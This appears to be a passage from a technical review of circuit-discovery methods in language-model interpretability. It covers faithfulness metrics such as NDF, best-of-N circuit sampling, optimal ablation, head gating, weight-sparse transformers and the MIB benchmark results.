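NDF ranges from 0 to 1 and is 1 when the circuit's score equals the model's. It decreases by the same amount whether the circuit scores too high or too low, so NFS values of 0.8 and 1.2 both give an NDF of 0.8.

In one of their examples from the MMLU marketing questions, the score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. It is −0.04 for the model, −0.16 on the corrupted query and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges:

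$$\text{NFS} = \frac{0.10 + 0.16}{-0.04 + 0.16} = 2.17, \qquad \text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{0.14}{0.12},\, 1\right) = 0 .$$

(Wu and Barez give an NFS of 2.15, which they presumably computed before rounding.) The circuit is a poor explanation of what the model did, despite an NFS above 2, because it favours the right answer while the model slightly favours the wrong ones.

NDF still depends on the corrupted query. Here the circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14. In another of the paper's examples, where the gap between the original and corrupted queries is 0.43, the same difference would give an NDF of 0.67. The new measure prevents extreme values from dominating an average, but a badly chosen corruption still affects it.

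### The best of ten circuits

EAP-IG sometimes fails on a query but finds a small, faithful circuit for it when it scores the edges on a paraphrase. Wu and Barez build their method, best-of-N sampling, on this observation:

1. Produce nine paraphrases of the query. For exam questions, GPT-4o rewrites the question. For arithmetic, the numbers change places. For IOI, nine other IOI sentences serve as paraphrases.
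2. Score all the edges separately on the query and on each paraphrase.
3. Build ten circuits of the same size, each from the highest-scoring edges of one version.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original query and keep the one with the highest NDF.

On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (1.3%) reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed 200,000 edges (51.7%) to reach the same level. Averaging the scores over the query and its paraphrases was no better than using the query alone, perhaps because averaging lowers the rank of edges that matter only for the original wording.

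The difference was also large in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where circuits of 5,000 edges (0.3%) reached an NDF of 0.4 and plain EAP-IG did not reach that with 300,000. Random edges have an NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2 on exam questions, so part of each score does not depend on which edges are chosen.

The improvement takes more computation. Finding and evaluating a circuit for an astronomy question took 132 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for plain EAP-IG with 20 steps. Step 4 also has to run again for each circuit size. Two faster variants reuse the edges of circuits found at other sizes. Their circuits are less faithful but still better than those of plain EAP-IG.

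### Whether the winning circuit is only lucky

Best-of-N sampling selects a circuit by its NDF and then reports the same NDF as its result. If each of ten circuits had a 10% chance of scoring above 0.6 by luck, the best of them would do so 65% of the time. The risk of a lucky score is higher for a single query, because the circuit has to match only one number and errors in its different parts can cancel out.

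Wu and Barez tested whether selection alone is enough by choosing the best of ten random circuits. The best circuit's NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, which rules out pure chance as an explanation for the small circuits. But random edges are much worse candidates than high-scoring edges, and selection may help more when the candidates are already nearly right.

Of two other variants, one adds random noise to the original query's edge scores, and the other replaces 10% or 30% of its circuit's edges at random. Both showed some potential to find small, faithful circuits on the astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from trying several variations of a circuit, even ones unrelated to the question's meaning.

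Their main reply is that the candidates share a common core. For one IOI query, they compared the task circuit with circuits from the query and five paraphrases, each with 500 edges. All seven circuits shared 66 edges, whereas seven random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the original query's, which shows that a paraphrase can recover edges missing from the query's circuit.

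This makes it unlikely that the circuits are unrelated accidents, but 66 edges are only 13% of each circuit. The rest can differ, and those differences determine which circuit wins. EAP-IG may also make the same mistake on similar prompts, so an edge that appears in every circuit isn't necessarily important.

They also removed the selected circuits, after which the rest of the model could no longer reproduce the answer. This happened with every discovery method they compared, including those that produced unfaithful circuits, so the test doesn't distinguish faithful circuits from unfaithful ones.

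The gender-bias experiment is stronger evidence because it measures something other than NDF. Wu and Barez used prompts such as "The doctor said that", with "The woman said that" as the corrupted version, and selected 50 on which GPT-2 Small strongly favoured the stereotypical pronoun. On 32 of these, the best of ten circuits had an NDF above 0.8. They used existing SAEs to find gender-related features in the best and the worst circuit for each prompt, set those features to zero in the model, and measured how much the bias fell:

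| Measure of bias | Best circuit | Worst circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in logits | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Difference in probability | 0.063 | 0.011 |

Features from the best circuits had a clearly larger effect, both in total and per feature. The effect was still modest, reducing the probability difference by only about 12% from its initial value of 0.542.

In a second test, they found one circuit for each of the 50 prompts without choosing among candidates. The 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8 reduced the logit difference by an average of 0.91, compared with 0.32 for the other 23. The model already had a somewhat larger logit bias on the first group's prompts and was more confident on them, so the circuits may not account for the whole gap.

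Both tests support NDF as a measure of whether a circuit contains useful features. Neither shows that a score of 0.6 reached by selection is as strong evidence of this as 0.6 reached without it. Both also used short sentences in GPT-2 Small instead of exam questions. A more direct test would choose the circuit with one corrupted query and score it with another.

A circuit with a high NDF can also be incomplete. For "The doctor said that", a circuit of 100 edges had an NDF above 0.9. The MLP in layer 9 had features related to women, but the only two nodes feeding it in the circuit had none, so the circuit doesn't show where that information came from. Wu and Barez worked out the meaning of these nodes by hand, and they have no automatic way to reduce a circuit of thousands of edges to something a person can read. Their method also explains only one output token, such as the letter of an answer.

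## Learned gates, fixed ablations and sparse models

Wu and Barez need a corrupted query because every edge outside a circuit still has to carry some value. Other methods use optimisation to find that value or to choose which components to remove. Others train the model so that fewer components take part in each task. In principle, none of these methods requires prompt pairs, though some of the studies used them. Most of the methods fit their settings to a whole dataset, so they produce task circuits.

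### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can damage the output. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, such as a name from another prompt or a value that later layers have never received. They call this spoofing. Optimal ablation keeps it to a minimum by replacing the value of a component $A$ with the constant

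$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of task prompts, $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ is a loss such as KL divergence. Gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it removes all the information the component carried about any particular prompt.

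Suppose a component's value $h$ is 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. The table gives the average squared error in whatever later layers compute from $h$:

| Later layers compute | Zero or mean ablation | Resampling ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h^2$ | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| $h$ | 4 | 8 | 4 |

When later layers compute $h^2$, they don't use the sign of $h$, so replacing $h$ with a constant 2 does no damage. Mean ablation replaces it with 0, a value that never occurs, and makes the component look important. When later layers compute $h$ itself, the sign matters and no constant does better than 0. Resampling does worse because it inserts the wrong sign half the time. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, so its loss can never be higher than that of zero ablation, mean ablation or resampling. Zero and the mean are both constants, and the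 loss from resampling is an average of the losses from different constants.

For the median attention head or MLP of GPT-2 Small on IOI, optimal ablation raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods measured was therefore not due to missing information. Optimal ablation used one set of ordinary task prompts, yet its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from counterfactual prompt pairs, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling.

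In a circuit, the best constants depend on which edges are missing, so the search has to learn the constants and the edges together, which ACDC and EAP can't do. Li and Janson's algorithm, uniform gradient sampling, gives each edge a coefficient $\alpha$ and passes on $\alpha$ times the real value plus $1 - \alpha$ times the constant. It samples these coefficients during training, learns a probability of keeping each edge, and penalises large circuits.

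With 1,000 edges, IOI circuits found and tested with optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than those found and tested with counterfactual prompts, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. This alone proves little, because optimal ablation chooses its constants to lower the loss. Comparing circuits with those that researchers found by hand is a better test. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84% to 85% below the manual circuit's. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuit was nearly optimal and that earlier tests had underrated it. Their argument assumes that the manual circuit contains the right components, which is plausible but is what such a test is meant to establish.

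A constant fitted to IOI prompts can also do part of the task. It can raise the logits of all common names, because the next token is always a name, though it can't favor the correct name over the other one in each prompt. The circuit could then be missing a component that detects that a name comes next.

### Masks over weights and edges

A method that learns which edges to keep still needs a second prompt if the deleted edges take their values from one. Uniform gradient sampling found an IOI circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss. In that experiment, the deleted edges carried activations from prompts with random names. HardConcrete gradient sampling, an older pruning technique that Li and Janson adapted to edges for comparison, used the same replacement activations. Both algorithms can use means or learned constants instead.

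DiscoGP, the method of Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, needs no corrupted activations because it sets everything it removes to zero. It learns an on–off mask for individual weights and another for the edges between components. Training combines three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.
- The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model, without the circuit, assigns equal probability to all the possible answers.
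- The sparsity loss is low when the masks keep few weights and edges.

Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because a patched activation can still contain information about the original prompt. They report that circuits found by patching had nearly random accuracy when everything else was set to zero, while DiscoGP's circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy. Removing DiscoGP's circuits also reduced the model to chance. The comparison favours DiscoGP because its circuits were trained for this test. Li and Janson's measurements suggest another reason why the circuits found by patching failed. If zeroing a typical component does nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, the zeros can make a circuit fail even when it has the necessary parts.

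The completeness result also has a weakness, because the completeness loss can favour components with no specific role in the task. Removing a component that the model needs for all text reduces performance on any task to chance.

### Gates on attention heads

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, learn only one number per attention head. This gate, $G_{\ell,h}$, multiplies the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ by a value between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed, and the gates minimise

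$$-\sum_{(x, y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{\ell, h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

where $y$ is the text that should follow prompt $x$ and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, clipped to keep it from dominating. The first term is ordinary next-token prediction. It gives no reason to open or close the gate of a head that doesn't matter, so the second term pushes such gates one way or the other:

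1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Starting from there, fit them with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1. Call the result $G^+$.
3. Starting from the same point, fit them with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 0. Call the result $G^-$.

| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Worse performance |
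| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1 - G^-)$ | No change |

A head with a $G^+$ of 0.9 and a $G^-$ of 0.1, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.81.

The target text can be many tokens long, so the method can cover tasks for which prompt pairs are hardly possible. Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with worked solutions and questions about syntax and common sense. The fitting takes minutes even for models of that size. On mathematics, 53% of the heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 26% on syntax and 27% on common sense. Nearly two thirds of the heads were irrelevant to syntax and to common sense.

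Which heads counted as facilitating varied a lot between ten runs with different random seeds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were:

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Redundancy could explain this. If either of two heads is enough, the pressure to close gates removes one at random, so the remaining head looks facilitating and the other looks irrelevant. A single run therefore finds one sufficient set of heads, and there may be many others. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

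They checked the scores by removing heads one at a time, and performance changed as expected from the table of roles. They did this in the same gated model that produced the scores, so the result mainly confirms the fit. Their comparison with patching is a more independent check. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, heads that patching had linked to in-context learning and abstract patterns had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. This comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs.

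The gates show which heads matter but not what they do. A contrastive version helps narrow down the heads' function by training the gates to keep performance on one form of a task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues posed six simple word tasks in two forms, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates were trained to disable the instruction form, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with an instruction but only to 92% with examples. When they were trained to disable the example form, accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with an instruction. Following instructions and learning from examples therefore seem to use partly separate heads, though how separate depends on the task. This version needs two forms of each task, but their tokens don't have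 to match.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with few connections to predict Python code, rather than removing parts of a finished model. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the fraction of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations at each node location to zero.

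The circuits' nodes are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the edges are nonzero weights. For each of 20 tasks with two possible completions, a learned mask keeps as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer. The mask is the same for all prompts and token positions. Nodes outside it are set to their average activation over the training data, so the search needs no counterfactual activations.

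Gao and colleagues had also tried patching, which gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. For example, in one task the model must decide whether a variable is a set or a string. The variable's name differs between pairs but is the same in both prompts of a pair, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, even though the model needs that part to find the variable's type.

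Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies whether it is single or double.

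The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the text so far, and another applies a threshold to that average to detect nesting. This explanation predicts that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's own score, because it comes from testing the unpruned model on new inputs.

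Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to reach the most capable models.

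Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps called bridges between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit for ending a line of code had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

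### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

In February 2026, a researcher who had replicated the study posted the results on an internet forum. The models had learned from simple stories, and the tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI with pronouns, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by less. But the researcher found several signs that the pruned circuits don't work as the full model does:

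- Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a male name had to produce "is" and a female name "when". It needed about 30 nodes for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task.
- In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every token and still works, because the only values left are ones that are strong on names and weak elsewhere.
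- Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names after pruning.
- Many circuits failed on new prompts. The IOI prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could simply choose the pronoun opposite to the second name. Out of 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits almost never gave the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

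Layer normalisation can also make a small circuit look better than it is. Suppose a node writes 1 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation reduces this to 0.1 if the residual stream has length 10, but only to 0.5 if pruning has shrunk the stream to length 2. Keeping the original scale during pruning led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

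Unlike the original, the replication used zero ablation, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The results therefore don't show that any particular circuit found by Gao and colleagues is wrong. But their algorithm also searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answer, so it could make the same kind of mistake.

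In a comment on the post, another researcher explained how such mistakes can arise. If one node raises the right answer's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither appears to matter. The researcher recommended deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would expose nodes that cancel each other out.

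Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged in their appendix that the circuits fail a stricter test, which sets each supposedly irrelevant node to values from other text instead of its mean. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unusual activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense task is evidence against this, at least for zero ablation, because the deletions in that task helped create an ability the model had no reason to have. The ICML 2026 conference abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes the validation as having "considerable rigor".

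The replication's author aims the criticism at pruning and not at sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse models without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule $f$ for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speech". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

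$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0},$$

where $\text{CE}_0$ is the normal prediction loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight partly restored. If removing the weight adds 0.0010 to the loss and the partial restoration leaves 0.0002 of that, the recovery is 0.8. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the loss, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and hold up on ten new samples of text.

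About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. This supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand, independently of how well pruning works. But most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, and a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes in those cases.

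### Sparse attention in existing models

It may be possible to make a model sparser without training it from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned trained models so that tokens exchange information through far fewer attention connections. They multiplied each attention weight by a random gate that is 1 (open) with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a set limit.

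This reduced performance only slightly. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and the loss of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Only 0.22% of the attention connections stayed active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. But as with GPT-2 without layer normalisation, a circuit found in the fine-tuned model may not explain the original.

Sparse attention makes circuits smaller, but Draye and colleagues still needed patching and prompt pairs to find them. They ranked components by their patching effects on a single pair and kept enough to explain 90% of the logit difference. Across IOI, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, the circuits in sparse models used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9.

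Sparse attention may help more with attribution graphs, which normally leave attention unexplained. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and calculated which heads carried each connection between features. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the connection from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. Because inactive attention connections contribute exactly zero, the calculation for a whole graph took minutes instead of hours.

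## How accurate the circuits are and what they cover

The studies behind these methods use three different tests of accuracy:

- Overlap compares the circuit's components with those of a circuit that researchers found earlier.
- Faithfulness compares the circuit's output with the full model's, after ablating everything outside the circuit.
- Intervention changes the components in the circuit and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

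A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if either of two groups of heads is enough for a task, a circuit made of one group can be fully faithful but share no heads with a reference circuit made of the other.

### Overlap with earlier circuits

Overlap scores use precision and recall. If $C$ is the set of components in the new circuit and $R$ the set in the reference circuit, then

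$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

The manual IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. A method that returns 40 heads, 20 of them in the manual circuit, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.61. Returning all 144 heads gives a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.18 and an F1 of 0.31. High precision alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. On Greater-Than, all 68 edges that ACDC kept were in the manual circuit, so its precision was 1, regardless of how many of that circuit's edges it missed.

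Franco and Crovella tested ACC this way. As the reference for each task and model, they took the first circuit that anyone had reported, and they describe ACC's performance as comparable to that of existing methods. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the first version of the ACC++ paper, repeated the comparison with ACC++:

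| Task and model | Methods compared with ACC++ |
|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | ACC, ACDC, EAP |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | ACC |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | ACC, ACDC, EAP, edge pruning |
| Gender pronoun, GPT-2 Small | ACC, edge pruning |

Edge pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They report that the circuits' precision, recall and F1 are comparable to ACC's. The comparison omits Gemma-2 2B, the model whose IOI circuit ACC++ shrank most, so these scores give no evidence about what that smaller circuit leaves out.

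The reference circuits came largely from patching, so a high score mainly shows that a method agrees with patching. That agreement is still informative for ACC++, which derives its edges from attention weights without patching. Agreement between EAP and ACDC is less informative because both measure a component by how its activation differs between the same two prompts.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the reference may be wrong or incomplete. The manual IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs and the generic heads that Ferrando and Voita found, so we can't use it to check whether such components belong in an ACC++ circuit. The reference also describes a whole task, while ACC++ traces one prompt at a time, and the circuit may differ between prompts.

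Franco and colleagues also compared the sizes of ACC and ACC++ circuits and intervened on the signals, but they didn't measure whole-circuit faithfulness in this evaluation. Ablating every edge missing from the circuit wouldn't be enough to measure it, because an ACC++ circuit has no edges for the content that a head copies. The ablation would therefore also delete the name that a Name Mover copies to the output.

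### A common test of faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and prompts. Researchers can develop a method on a public test set and submit their circuits to an online leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark for an open competition, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

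The circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and multiple-choice science questions from a school-level test called ARC. The answer to each colour question is already in the prompt, so that task tests whether the model can pick the right letter. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each task includes only the models that get at least 75% of its answers right.

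Each prompt has a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the values of the edges outside the circuit. For each method, the organisers scored nine circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. They computed faithfulness from the logit difference between the two prompts' correct answers.

Plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the distance score on which information flow routes did poorly, and lower is better. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. If the faithfulness were 1.5 at every size, the CPR would improve to 1.5, but the CMD would worsen to 0.5. Researchers can therefore use CPR to find components that help the model do well, and CMD to explain what the model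 does, including its mistakes.

The best circuits by CPR can differ from the best by CMD. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, EAP has a CPR of 1.20 and a CMD of 0.03. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.20 would have a CMD of at least 0.20, so the two figures must come from different sets of circuits. Patching every edge individually gives a CPR of 2.30 on the same task, whereas a perfect copy of the model would score 1. One way a circuit can exceed 1 is by leaving out components that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the Negative Name Movers.

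Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Random edges have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, which suggests that the benchmark measures circuit size on a linear scale. On such a scale, a method has a CMD of 0.75 if its circuits are useless up to 50% of the edges and then improve steadily to the full model. If its circuits were worthless only up to 3% of the edges and all larger ones matched the model, its CMD would be 0.03. In GPT-2 Small, 3% is about 1,000 edges, already more than a person can read, so a good CMD is weak evidence about circuits small enough to understand.

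To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark converts them all to edges. A whole node counts as all its outgoing edges, and each coordinate of its output counts as an equal share of them. If a node has 100 outgoing edges and a circuit includes half of its output coordinates, those coordinates count as 50 edges.

### Results of the shared task

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, for example by averaging the edge scores of EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. Nikankin and colleagues changed how edges are selected. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others, so they removed edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with an exact optimisation. Brunello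 and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table gives the CMD of the main baseline methods and of the best submission. The three versions of EAP differ in the baseline activation they use to score an edge: the component's mean activation, a learned constant of the kind Li and Janson propose, or the component's activation on the counterfactual prompt.

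| Task and model | Random edges | EAP, mean | EAP, learned constant | EAP, counterfactual | EAP-IG | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.25 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.07 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
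| Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.16 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ARC (hard questions), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.20 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

The submissions improved on EAP-IG only slightly, partly because EAP-IG's scores on IOI and arithmetic were already close to zero. Some submissions' results varied widely between models or tasks. The path method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen. The optimised-selection method did well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama. That task has only 50 private test questions, so its results are less certain than those for IOI, which has 1,000.

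These results provide little evidence about methods that don't use a second prompt, because the submissions relied on counterfactual activations. Arad and colleagues list neither RelP nor ACC++ among the methods. The evidence for RelP comes from its correlations with patching and its comparison with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement.

The versions of EAP that use a mean or a learned constant come closest to showing how much accuracy is lost without the second prompt. Their scores don't use counterfactual activations, though they still need a wrong answer for the logit difference. EAP with means did worse than EAP with counterfactual activations on all 11 combinations of task and model, but it closed 64% to 96% of the gap between random edges and the counterfactual version. The difference was largest on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the setting in which researchers have tested most of these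 methods, and there was almost no difference on IOI in Llama.

The learned constants did not help consistently either. They halved the distance on the colour questions but made no difference on IOI in GPT-2 Small, even though Li and Janson got good results for single components there.

### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit has no single faithfulness score, because the score depends on what replaces the missing parts. Suppose one component $N$ detects that a name comes next, and another component $I$ carries which name it is. The logit difference is $N \cdot I$. On both prompts $N$ is 1, while $I$ is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual one. On average, $N$ is 0.2 in ordinary text and $I$ is 0. The faithfulness of two possible circuits is then:

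| Value of missing components | Circuit with $I$ only | Circuit with $N$ and $I$ |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual activation | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.2 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |

With counterfactual activations, $N$ keeps its normal value of 1 even when it is outside the circuit, so $I$ seems to do the task alone. Zero ablation removes $N$, and the circuit then produces nothing. Both results are correct. Counterfactual ablation measures whether the circuit explains the choice between two names, while zero ablation measures whether the circuit can produce the answer without the rest of the model.

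Differences of this size occur in real circuits. For example, patching-based circuits collapsed when Yu and colleagues switched to zero ablation. Two methods can therefore be compared meaningfully only if both scores use the same ablation. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under several ablations, as RelP's lead over integrated gradients did.

### Whether the benchmark favours patching

MIB scores circuits by patching in counterfactual activations, and EAP estimates the effect of that patching. A method that measures contributions relative to zero estimates a different quantity. In the example above, it would include both $N$ and $I$, and MIB would count $N$ as an unnecessary edge.

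MIB's test on the model with a known IOI circuit avoids this problem. The scores are areas under the ROC curve:

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.77 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating embeddings | 0.71 |
| Random edges | 0.44 |

EAP did better here with mean activations than with counterfactual ones, the reverse of its results on every other task. This supports the suspicion that part of the advantage of counterfactual activations comes from matching the test. But the difference is small, it comes from a single artificial model, and the best method used counterfactual activations.

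The patching test is still worth keeping because it measures the effect of a real intervention, so a method can't pass just because its scores add up correctly. A method that only approximates patching can also fail, as EAP did on the hard ARC questions with a distance of 0.18. Everyone uses the same prompts and ablation, so researchers can't choose a test that suits their own method.

The penalty for generic components is also small. If 500 of GPT-2 Small's edges were generic and had the highest scores, they would take up 1.5% of the size scale and add roughly 0.015 to the distance. Information flow routes scored 0.42 on IOI in that model, which generic edges alone could explain only if they filled about 40% of the ranking ahead of the useful edges. The test may be somewhat unfair to the routes, but their ranking of edges is probably also less accurate.

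A fairer benchmark would add a second score, computed with mean or zero ablation. If a method that doesn't use counterfactual prompts did well on both scores, the evidence for it would be much stronger than for any such method now.

### Intervening on the circuit's parts

Many studies of per-prompt methods test circuits with interventions instead of measuring faithfulness. Interventions are an easier test to pass. They show that the chosen components affect the answer, but not that the circuit includes everything important.

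*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), which presents the earliest of the three methods based on attention signals, reports that the edges in its graph of GPT-2's heads generally lie on paths that affect IOI performance. The effect on performance is the informative result, because each edge represents a direct effect on an attention score by construction.

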